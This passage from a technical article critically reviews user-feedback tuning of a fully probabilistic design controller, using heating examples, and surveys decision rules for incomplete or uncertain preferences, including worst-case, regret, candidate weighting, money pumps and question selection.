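People can hardly choose the weight w or the exploration parameter ν before they have seen the system run. Kárný and Siváková therefore let the user watch the controller and give it school marks. A second controller, which runs the same algorithm more slowly, adjusts w and ν in response. The published tests used simulated systems and two users at a time, and their results were mixed.

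### From marks to parameters

Every ten steps, the user looks at the latest states and actions and gives a mark from 1 (best) to 5. The tuning controller then lowers, keeps or raises w and does the same with ν, which gives it nine options. Each change was 0.1 in the 2021 tests. In the 2023 tests, it was 0.1 for w and 0.3 for ν. If the user gives no mark, the controller assumes the last mark still holds.

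The tuning task has the same form as the main one. The nine changes are its actions, the marks determine its states, and a good mark is its desired state. The controller learns from experience how likely each change is to bring a good mark. Since it has no preference among the changes themselves, its own weight is zero. It picks each change with probability proportional to its estimated chance of success raised to the power ν + 1, by the power formula derived earlier.

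Suppose a person wants the room comfortable and the heater off, and the controller starts with w at 0.3 and ν at 1. The heater runs 40% of the time and the room is comfortable 42% of the time. The person finds this too cold and rates it 4. If the tuning controller lowers w to 0.2, the heater runs 54% of the time and the room is comfortable 46% of the time. A better rating after the next ten hours would make the controller more likely to lower w again.

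Ten hours is a short trial, though. The change adds less than half an hour of comfort on average, and the number of comfortable hours in ten varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6. About a third of the time, the person would have fewer comfortable hours in the ten after the change than in the ten before it, and might reasonably give a worse mark to a change in the right direction.

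The two papers also define success differently. The 2021 paper counts only a mark of 1 as success, so a strict user's marks could improve from 5 to 2 and the controller would still record two failures. In 2023, Siváková and Kárný instead recorded whether each mark was better than, the same as or worse than the previous one, and counted only "better" as success.

This helps with strict users but causes a problem with satisfied ones, because a user who always gives a 1 can't give a better mark. Suppose the controller starts with one imaginary observation of each result, so every change has a one-in-three chance of success. If it leaves the settings alone six times and the mark stays at 1 each time, its estimate of the chance that "no change" succeeds falls to one in nine. At ν = 1 it would then leave the settings alone only 1.4% of the time, although the user likes them. Counting an unchanged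 mark of 1 as a success would fix this.

The controller also has few marks to learn from. The 2021 version has to learn what happens in 45 situations, because there are five possible marks and nine changes. A run of 500 steps gives it at most 50 marks. The 2023 version has 27 situations and up to 80 marks, which is at most about three per situation.

### Stopping the regress

The tuning controller has its own parameters. Someone has to decide how often to ask for marks, how large the changes should be, and what weight and exploration parameter to use. A third controller could tune these from further feedback, but its own parameters would then need a fourth controller, and so on.

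Kárný and Siváková "cut by force" this regress. They give the tuning controller a weight of zero, because every change is equally acceptable, and the same ν as the main controller. They set the two step sizes and the interval between marks by hand. They hope the parameters left at the upper level will have little influence on the results, and propose tuning them automatically later by reducing modelling errors.

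None of the reported tests varies the interval or the step sizes, so they don't show whether these have little influence. The interval probably matters. Kárný and Siváková argue that it should be at least as long as the planning horizon, which should cover the time the system takes to respond. In their 2021 simulation, they planned 100 steps ahead but requested a mark every ten. In that system, 99% of any deviation carries over to the next step, so if the actions stay the same, 90% of it remains after ten steps. A user's mark could therefore largely reflect the settings from before the latest change.

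### The 2021 test

The two users took part in the 500-step simulation described earlier for fixed weights. They had to aim for state 7 while using action 4. These goals conflict slightly, because action 4 tends to hold the system near state 8. The users knew the prices of the actions, which ranged from 0 for action 4 to 3 for actions 1 and 7.

| Run | Total price of actions |
|---|---|
| No wish about actions, w = 0 | 576 |
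| Fixed w = 0.3 | 134 |
| Fixed w = 10 | 0 |
| User 1 gives marks | 350 |
| User 2 gives marks | 610 |

For comparison, choosing actions at random would cost about 857 on average.

The fixed weight of 0.3 gave a lower price than either user achieved, but that alone doesn't make it better, because the table leaves out the states. This omission is also why a weight of 10 looks perfect. A user might accept a higher price for actions to reach state 7 more often. Kárný and Siváková show the states only in charts and assign them no price, so it is hard to judge what User 1 gained from a price of 350 instead of 134.

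User 2's result is harder to defend. This user's run cost more than the run with no wish about actions, and it reached state 7 less often than User 1's. According to Kárný and Siváková, User 1 marked consistently, while User 2 gave a different mark almost every time. They regard the difference as a sign that users influence the result, as intended. But with about one mark per situation, the tuning controller may have had too little feedback to choose well for much of the run. A run with random marks would have shown how much of either result came from the user.

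Kárný and Siváková add that an expert could, with some effort, find a reasonable fixed compromise such as 0.3. The need for an expert is the best argument for feedback, since most users don't have one to call on. The tests don't support this argument, because they don't compare the expert's effort with the user's.

### The 2023 test with an easy target

Siváková and Kárný then had two users rate their 800-step heating simulation. They told the users to prefer state 8, which the system reaches easily, and action 4. This time they assigned penalties to the states as well, from 0 for state 8 to 4 for states 1 and 15.

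| Run | Price of actions | Price of states | Total | Steps with action 4 | Steps in state 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wish about actions, w = 0 | 1,086 | 370 | 1,456 | 170 | 440 |
| Fixed w = 0.3 | 181 | 475 | 656 | 698 | 335 |
| User 1 gives marks | 281 | 403 | 684 | 614 | 403 |
| User 2 gives marks | 219 | 420 | 639 | 692 | 386 |

User 2 took the desired action almost as often as the fixed compromise did and spent 51 more steps in the desired state. Siváková and Kárný call this the best result of their experiments.

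The total price is only weak evidence for that verdict. User 2's total is 17 lower than the fixed compromise's, but the counts in the table imply that the fixed run's total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 23 if the steps were independent. It would vary more if neighbouring steps tend to have similar prices, as they usually do in a heating system. All the runs used the same random seed, which makes them easier to compare but leaves open whether the order would hold with another seed.

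As before, the ranking depends on how much a unit of state price matters relative to a unit of action price. If this ratio is below 0.69, the fixed weight of 0.3 is the best of the four runs. User 2's run is best between 0.69 and about 3.6, and User 1's is best from there to about 24. Above that, the run with no wish about actions is best.

Both users therefore got sensible compromises between the two fixed runs without choosing a number. This is the most encouraging result in the two papers. However, Siváková and Kárný report no results for fixed weights between 0 and 0.3, and one of those weights might have given the same compromise without any marks.

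They consider the numerical comparison "of secondary importance" because users differ in what they are willing to give up. On that view, user satisfaction is the main result, and the marks suggest that both users were satisfied. But nobody marked the runs with fixed parameters, so we can't tell whether feedback made the users more satisfied than a fixed weight of 0.3 would have. The users also judged the runs against a goal they were assigned, not one of their own.

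Repeating the experiment exactly would be difficult because the published equation for the heating system appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it makes disturbances grow by about half at every step, so the temperature would soon become impossibly large. The system becomes stable if the first coefficient is a constant and the other two delays are one step shorter, which is probably the intended equation.

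### The 2023 test with a hard target

State 6 was harder to reach, and Siváková and Kárný had found its best fixed setting, ν = 5, only by trying many values. They then asked two users to aim for state 6, with no preference about actions, to see whether the users' marks could lead to a good ν without that search.

Feedback worked for User 1. ν stayed between 2 and 5 for most of the run, and state 6 occurred more often than any other. User 2 gave stricter marks, ν fell to 0.1, and state 6 remained uncommon. Siváková and Kárný explain that the tuning controller responded to the poor marks by exploring more, which made the results worse and led to a "dead end". Their price table covers only the easy target, so they give no figures for the case where feedback failed.

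The shared ν probably made the dead end worse. If one of the nine changes is twice as likely to improve the mark as each of the others, the tuning controller picks it 89% of the time at ν = 5, 33% at ν = 1 and 21% at ν = 0.1. A low ν therefore makes the main controller less effective and the tuning controller less able to correct it. Giving the tuning controller its own fixed exploration parameter would avoid this, but would add one more number to set by hand.

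Siváková and Kárný conclude that the results depend on how the user assigns marks and that bad feedback makes them worse. But strict marks are not necessarily bad feedback. State 6 was rare, so a low mark was accurate. A procedure for people with no training in decision theory should cope with a user who accurately reports being dissatisfied.

### Recovering from a bad starting guess

Kárný's 2013 chapter tests an earlier part of the method without any marks. It examines whether the designed strategy can learn from outcomes when it starts with a poor guess. In each of 100 rounds, the controller chooses between two decisions, and the person wants a particular value of each of two attributes. The controller has to learn the true probabilities, which are as follows.

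| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First attribute as desired | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Second attribute as desired | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both as desired | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With equal weights on the attributes, decision 2 is slightly better because its first two probabilities add up to 0.95, compared with 0.90 for decision 1. Kárný deliberately started the designed strategy from a poor estimate of the best strategy, one that chose decision 1 80% of the time. He compared it with a naive strategy, which always takes the decision that currently looks best, and with the optimal strategy, which always takes decision 2. The numbers in brackets are the averages expected under the true probabilities, given the decisions each strategy made.

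| Strategy | Rounds with decision 2 | First attribute as desired | Second attribute as desired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 55 (60) | 37 (30) |
| Designed | 60 | 57 (51) | 50 (42) |
| Optimal | 100 | 55 (45) | 58 (50) |

The designed strategy recovered from its bad start and chose decision 2 more often as the run went on. Kárný reports that it converged in runs of 1,000 rounds or more, but gives no figures for those runs.

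The size of its advantage is less certain. The designed strategy had 107 successes across both attributes and the naive one had 92, but the expected lead is only 3, not 15. Kárný also concludes from the run that only the second attribute responds to the decision. The true probability of the first attribute in fact differs by 0.15 between the two decisions, but chance hid the difference in this run. The designed strategy has a clearer advantage for someone who needs both attributes at once, with 29 expected successes against 20.

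The naive strategy's complete failure was also partly due to luck. The strategy doesn't use the deliberately bad guess, so it rates the two decisions equally before any data arrive. It happened to start with decision 1 and never switched. If it had started with decision 2 and had good early results, it could have stayed with the better decision throughout. Measuring how often such a strategy gets stuck would take many runs with different seeds.

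### Later work

The researchers knew they needed more evidence. In 2021, Kárný and Siváková announced a large study with many random runs. Siváková's 2022 slides list experiments with more users and more realistic systems among the open tasks. The 2023 paper gives "representative samples" of further simulations, but it still uses one fixed seed and reports no averages.

A wider user test began in June 2023. *Beta- Version of Application for Preference Tailoring* (Siváková, 2023) presented a Python application for collecting users' marks and invited the audience to take part. The test aimed to find out how different people rate similar behaviour and whether the results satisfy them.

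No published results from that survey have turned up. On the website of ÚTIA, the Prague institute where Kárný works, the publication list *Tereza Siváková* has no entry after 2023. The list *Ing. Miroslav Kárný, DrSc* includes journal articles from 2024 to 2026 on discounted design, the pooling of probabilities and prior distributions, but none of their titles mentions user feedback. Work on the theory continues, for instance in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, but the evidence for tuning by marks still consists of the small tests from 2021 and 2023.

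### What a convincing test would measure

An easy way to start would be to simulate users. The researcher gives each one a hidden trade-off between states and actions and a marking style, such as strict, lenient or erratic. Since the trade-off is known, the researcher can work out the best fixed w and ν for that user, then measure over hundreds of random seeds how close the tuning controller gets to them and after how many marks. Varying the interval and the step sizes in the same simulations would test whether they have as little influence as hoped.

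Tests with people need enough participants to show whether their preferences differ. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), for example, 193 people answered questions about policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, and 128 of them had preferences that no other participant shared. The paper notes that if most people had wanted the same thing, a single policy would have been enough for everyone. Likewise, if most users of a heating system are content with w = 0.3, they gain nothing by giving marks.

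Each participant should state their own wishes, then judge stretches of behaviour from the tuned controller, a good fixed setting and a rival method, without knowing which is which. If participants chose between the tuned controller and an alternative by tossing a coin, there would be a 25% chance that both of two participants preferred the tuned controller, but only about a 2% chance that at least 15 of 20 did.

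Tuning by marks should be compared with a method that suits the task. Kárný and Siváková set aside methods based on a series of questions because they find them cumbersome for sequential decisions, but they don't test this. For heating, *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) describes a direct competitor, which keeps a probability distribution over the room temperature a person likes best. Unlike tuning by marks, it has a stopping rule that can end the questions once the range of plausible temperatures is narrow enough.

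The test should also measure users' effort and how well the method predicts their preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) scores a method by the probability it gives to the answer a user prefers, tracks this score over time, and asks users how mentally demanding they found the process. After the tuning, a researcher could similarly show participants two new stretches of behaviour and check whether the learned w predicts which one they prefer. If it doesn't, a good final mark may only mean that the last ten steps happened to go well.

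## Keeping several candidates instead of selecting one

Even when a user's marks tune the weights, the controller works from one ideal distribution at a time. A designer who doesn't know which candidate is right can keep several and choose a strategy that guards against the worst one or takes into account how probable each one is. The designer can also accept that the user has no preference on some points, or ask another question.

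### Guarding against the worst candidate

Minimum-divergence selection judges a strategy by the candidate closest to it. The worst-case rule judges it by the candidate furthest away, and picks the strategy r that achieves

min over r of [ max over q in C of D(c_r||q) ].

Suppose the person wants the room comfortable "50 to 90% of the time". If we take this literally, the candidate set C includes ideals in which the room is never cold, and every strategy has an infinite divergence from those. The designer therefore has to narrow the set first, for example by allowing only candidates that match the strategy under consideration in everything except the probability of comfort.

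| Heater on | Room comfortable | Divergence from the 50% candidate | Divergence from the 90% candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.511 |
| Always | 60% | 0.020 | 0.311 |

As shown earlier, selection accepts any strategy that heats at least two thirds of the time, while the worst-case rule picks the strategy that always heats. The upper end of the range also affects the result under the worst-case rule, which it doesn't under selection. With equipment that could produce any level of comfort, the rule's target would be 73%, which is equally far from both ends. If the person had said "50 to 99%", the target would be 85%.

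Constant heating, the more cautious choice, uses electricity for eight more hours a day than heating two thirds of the time. It replaces four cold hours with 2.4 comfortable ones and 1.6 hot ones. For someone who would have been content with 50%, the extra electricity use and the hot hours come from guarding against a demand they never had.

Preference-robust optimisation applies the same idea to utility functions. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage consider every utility function that fits what is known about a person, such as a few choices between lotteries and a dislike of risk. They then choose the decision whose lowest expected utility across these functions is highest. The case for this, as summarised by Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, is that a few comparisons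 seldom identify one function, and relying on an approximation is risky when similar functions are just as plausible. Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, extends the approach to several attributes rated by several experts and tests it on the choice of an emergency supplier.

The worst-case rule can go wrong when, for example, a person ranks comfortable above cold and cold above hot. If comfortable has a utility of 1, hot has 0, and cold has an unknown utility u between them, heating has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.1u and not heating has 0.3 + 0.6u. Heating is therefore better only when u is below 0.6. The worst-case rule evaluates both options at the least favourable value, u = 0, where a cold room is as bad as a hot one, so it always selects heating, even if the person hardly minds the cold. At u = 0.9,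 not heating would score 0.84 and heating 0.69.

*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this caution by taking a central member of the set as the best estimate and letting the designer decide how far the worst case may lie from it. Suppose the person has said enough to put u between 0.4 and 1. The central value, 0.7, favours leaving the heater off, but the controller switches to heating once the designer allows the worst case to lie more than 0.1 below it. Whether the heater runs then depends on a caution setting that the person didn't choose.

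Another remedy is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the amount a strategy loses compared with the best strategy for the same candidate. If u can be anything from 0 to 1, the regret is at most 0.2 for constant heating and 0.3 for never heating, but only 0.12 for heating 60% of the time. Regret excludes losses that no strategy could avoid, so an unachievable candidate has less influence on the choice.

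### Weighting the candidates

The worst-case rule gives an implausible candidate as much influence as a plausible one. A probability distribution over the candidates avoids this if the designer can justify the probabilities.

The hierarchical form of fully probabilistic design, which Quinn and colleagues developed, already puts probabilities on distributions. It treats the distribution A of some quantity as unknown and looks for the best weights S(A) over the possibilities. The designer supplies an ideal A_I for the quantity and an ideal S_I for the weights. The solution is

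S(A) ∝ S_I(A) exp( −D(A||A_I)/τ ),

where the "temperature" τ controls how strongly the weights favour distributions close to A_I. If the designer leaves the weights "to the fate" instead of supplying S_I, all the weight falls on the closest distribution. Keeping several possibilities is thus itself a preference that the designer has to state.

Quinn and colleagues weight possible distributions around one fixed ideal. Applying their formula to several candidate ideals would extend their method. If the candidates were five levels of comfort with equal starting weights, a designer could adjust those weights using the divergence that remains under the best strategy for each level.

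| Ideal probability of comfort | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.195 | 0.159 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.110 | 0.014 |

As τ falls, the weights approach the result of minimum-divergence selection, including its bias towards goals that are easy to meet. But a heater's limits are not evidence of what its owner wants. A designer who wants the weights to express uncertainty about what the person wants should base them on what the person has said and leave out the divergence.

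The designer still needs one strategy. The obvious choice is the one with the smallest average divergence, but this average can be rewritten as

Σ wₖ D(c||qₖ) = D(c||g) − ln G,

where g is the weighted geometric mean of the candidates, rescaled to sum to one, and G is the sum before rescaling. Only the first term depends on the strategy. Minimising the average therefore amounts to using the single ideal g, which for five equally weighted levels has 72% comfort. The geometric mean also gives every candidate the veto that it gave every citizen earlier.

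In decisions with several criteria, many value functions may fit a person's answers. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, consider it somewhat arbitrary to base a recommendation on only one of them. The established alternative is to sample many compatible functions and report how often each option comes first. If all values of u are equally likely, heating comes first for 60% of them.

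Arcidiacono and colleagues question the equal weights. They derive a reference function from the person's comparisons and give other functions less weight the further they are from it. If the reference value of u were 0.8 and the weight fell linearly to zero at u = 0, heating would win only 39% of the time. Reporting this percentage is more candid than presenting one answer as certain, but changing the weights can reverse the recommendation. The percentage also omits the size of the wins and losses, so it can favor an option that wins narrowly under most candidates but loses badly under the rest.

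### Leaving the gaps open

Weighting the candidates assumes that one of them is right. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that preferences can be incomplete for two reasons. A company may have seen too few of a customer's choices, or the customer may be unable to compare some options.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that it can be rational to be unable to compare two options. In one of their examples, someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and then the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. If the two outings had been equal in value, the person should now prefer bowling, but many people would still have no preference. They also argue that nobody with a finite mind could hold consistent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, so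 rationality can't require it.

Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* gives a mathematical reason to keep the set. It shows that dropping completeness from a standard list of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a convex set of expected utilities. On this view, the set fully describes the person's preferences, and a rule that picks one member attributes preferences to the person that they don't have.

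A person who keeps several candidates still has to choose an option. Jansen and colleagues describe two rules for people with imprecise beliefs, and both carry over to imprecise tastes. Maximality rejects an option if some other option is better under every candidate. E-admissibility rejects an option unless it is best under at least one candidate. Suppose the heater has a low setting that makes the room cold, comfortable and hot with probabilities 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20. Maximality allows this setting because neither "on" nor "off" is better for every u. E-admissibility rejects it because "on" or "off" is better at each value of u. If the controller may randomise, both rules reject the low setting, because using "on" 45% of the time and "off" otherwise is better for every u.

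The philosopher Caspar Hare's prospectism is E-admissibility applied to tastes. It permits an action if the action has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the person's preferences. Bales and colleagues reject it because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an action is permissible if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out.

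The two principles differ on a case of Hare's. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains item A and which contains item B, and the person has no preference between the items, even if one comes with a dollar. A second toss then puts a dollar in the right-hand box, and the person sees this. Prospectism requires taking the right-hand box, because it offers the same chances of A and B as the left-hand box, plus a dollar, and so is better under every completion. Competitiveness also permits the left-hand box, because whichever way the first toss fell, the person has no preference between the contents of the boxes.

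Bales and colleagues note that prospectism's verdict depends on the odds being even. If a die roll made A five times as likely to be in the left-hand box, prospectism would permit choosing that box, since someone who valued A far more than the other item would want it. This is awkward for prospectism, because its appeal in this case is that the agent gets the dollar without giving anything up.

For a controller that decides every hour, however, prospectism gives the better advice. Over a hundred rounds, always taking the same box yields about fifty of each item, but someone who always takes the left-hand box forgoes a hundred dollars. Competitiveness also gives no guidance in many ordinary cases. Suppose heating makes the room hot on a mild night and comfortable on a freezing one, while not heating makes it comfortable on the mild night and cold on the freezing one. Each action is worse than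 the other on one of the nights, so neither meets the condition.

### The threat of a sure loss

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead a person through a series of trades to a sure loss. Suppose a household has heating plan A, which warms the evenings, and has no preference between A and plan B, which warms the mornings. Plan B+ adds a free hour a month to plan B. The household prefers B+ to B but has no preference between B+ and A. It may swap A for B, pay ten cents to upgrade to B+, and then swap B+ for A. It then has its original plan and ten cents less, and it can repeat the cycle.

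Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2017) reports that Martin Peterson calls this version weak, because the household's preferences permit each swap but don't require them all. Peterson still holds that no theory of rationality should permit a series of choices that the person knows will end in a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses arguments of this type to defend the claim that rationality requires complete preferences.

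One reply is that the household can remember its earlier choices or commit to a plan. If it refuses to end up with something worse than what it has already given up, it won't make the last swap, since A minus ten cents is worse than the A it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal choice rule meant to keep agents with incomplete preferences from sure losses. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice, the general policy of sticking to a plan. But the policy demands less of the household than of people with circular preferences, because the household only has to turn down a swap it has no preference about, while they must at some point turn down one they want.

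*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about artificial agents, adds that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) argues that a person wants to choose well in the situation they face, rather than be consistent across hypothetical ones, so any rule that never picks a dominated action counts as rational. This doesn't excuse the household, which still loses ten cents, but it allows rules that avoid the loss without completing the preferences.

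A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent following the paper's rule acts as if its preferences were complete from its first choice onwards. Even if this is true, it still matters who supplies the missing preference. If the household supplies it through its own first choice, the designer doesn't have to invent one for the household.

Kaivanto counts each possible completion of the person's preferences as a vote. If the person prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them, three strict rankings are possible, and A+ comes first in two of them. Always following the vote gives one fixed ranking, which prevents the pump. But the count depends on which options the designer lists. With nine versions of A, each slightly better than the last, the best version comes first in nine of the ten possible rankings, although nobody has learned anything about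 how A compares with B. The vote also fills the gap in the person's preferences, so it doesn't suit someone who regards that gap as real.

### Asking one more question

If preferences are incomplete only because information is missing, the designer can ask for it. Chen and colleagues warn that too many questions can make the answers worse, so each question should be as informative as possible. Their method finds the outcome whose utility is least certain, then asks the person to choose between getting that outcome for sure and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It sets the odds so that either answer halves the remaining range of possible utilities for that outcome.

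The designer would ask the person who ranks cold between comfortable and hot whether they prefer a cold room to an even chance of a comfortable or a hot one. If the person prefers the gamble, u is below 0.5 and the heater should run. If not, u could still be on either side of 0.6, so the designer has to ask again. When all values of u are equally likely, halving the range of possible values with each question takes two questions on average to settle what the heater should do.

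If the odds are changed to a 60% chance of comfort and a 40% chance of heat, one question is enough to settle which action to take. It splits the candidates at the value of u where the best action changes, which isn't the middle of the range. If all values of u are equally likely, the answer raises the average utility from 0.65 to 0.69, the same gain as turning nearly one hot hour a day into a comfortable one.

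In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) choose questions to suit the decision at hand. They apply their method to a homelessness agency deciding how to allocate scarce housing. Surveys of this kind usually ask only about ten questions, so asking about preferences that don't affect the choice of policy would be wasteful. The best questions also depend on whether the final recommendation maximises worst-case utility or minimises worst-case regret.

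In the heater example, no single question about u improves the guarantee under worst-case utility, because the person might answer that u is below the threshold, which leaves u = 0 possible and the guaranteed utility at 0.6. Under regret, asking whether u is below 0.6 is clearly useful, because either answer reduces the worst regret from 0.12 to zero. Worst-case utility may suit a cautious final decision, but it can fail to distinguish a useful question from a useless one. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* nevertheless uses worst-case utility for its recommendations, and allows for errors in people's answers when it narrows the set.

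As with the choice between repairs, no question is needed when every candidate leads to the same strategy. Arcidiacono and colleagues describe a similar test, which calls one option "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good under every compatible value function. With ideal distributions, candidates can differ considerably and still agree on the strategy. If the ideal outcomes (q_cold, q_comf, q_hot) are the same for both heater settings and the actions have even odds, the best strategy turns the heater on with odds of

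q_comf^0.3 × q_hot^0.2 / q_cold^0.5 to 1.

The ideals (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.117, 0.7, 0.183) both lead to heating 65% of the time, so a designer who is undecided between them can use either.

How the designer treats the actions also affects which questions are worth asking the person. For "comfortable 80% of the time", any change in the split between cold and hot alters the even-odds strategy. If the actions are left to the fate, the heater should always run when the odds above are greater than 1, which they are unless the ideal probability of hot is below about 2%. The designer then only needs to ask whether the person could accept a hot room for half an hour a day, not how to divide the other 20%.

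### When to prefer each approach to selection

It makes sense to start by computing the best strategy for each of a varied sample of candidates. If the strategies agree, selecting one candidate does no harm and saves work. If they disagree and the person is available, asking them about the disagreement is better than using any rule to fill gaps in their preferences, as long as the improvement is worth the effort of answering.

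When the person can't answer in time, the choice of rule depends on how serious a mistake would be and what the designer knows. The worst-case rule suits decisions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo under at least one reading of the person's wishes, for example when a hot room might harm an infant. The designer should first remove candidates that nobody could hold, because a single extreme one can decide the result. Worst-case regret is preferable if the controller can't reach some of the candidates. For frequent, reversible decisions, it is better to weight the candidates, provided the weights come from evidence such as earlier answers or the choices of similar people.

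If the person has thought about the options and still can't rank them, further questions may only produce an arbitrary answer. The designer should then remove any option that is worse than another under every candidate, let the person pick from the rest, and have the controller remember the choice so that later swaps don't leave the person worse off. Selecting one candidate is still the simplest method when the person wants a firm minimum that the equipment can't reach, such as comfort at least 90% of the time, because it keeps the number the person named.
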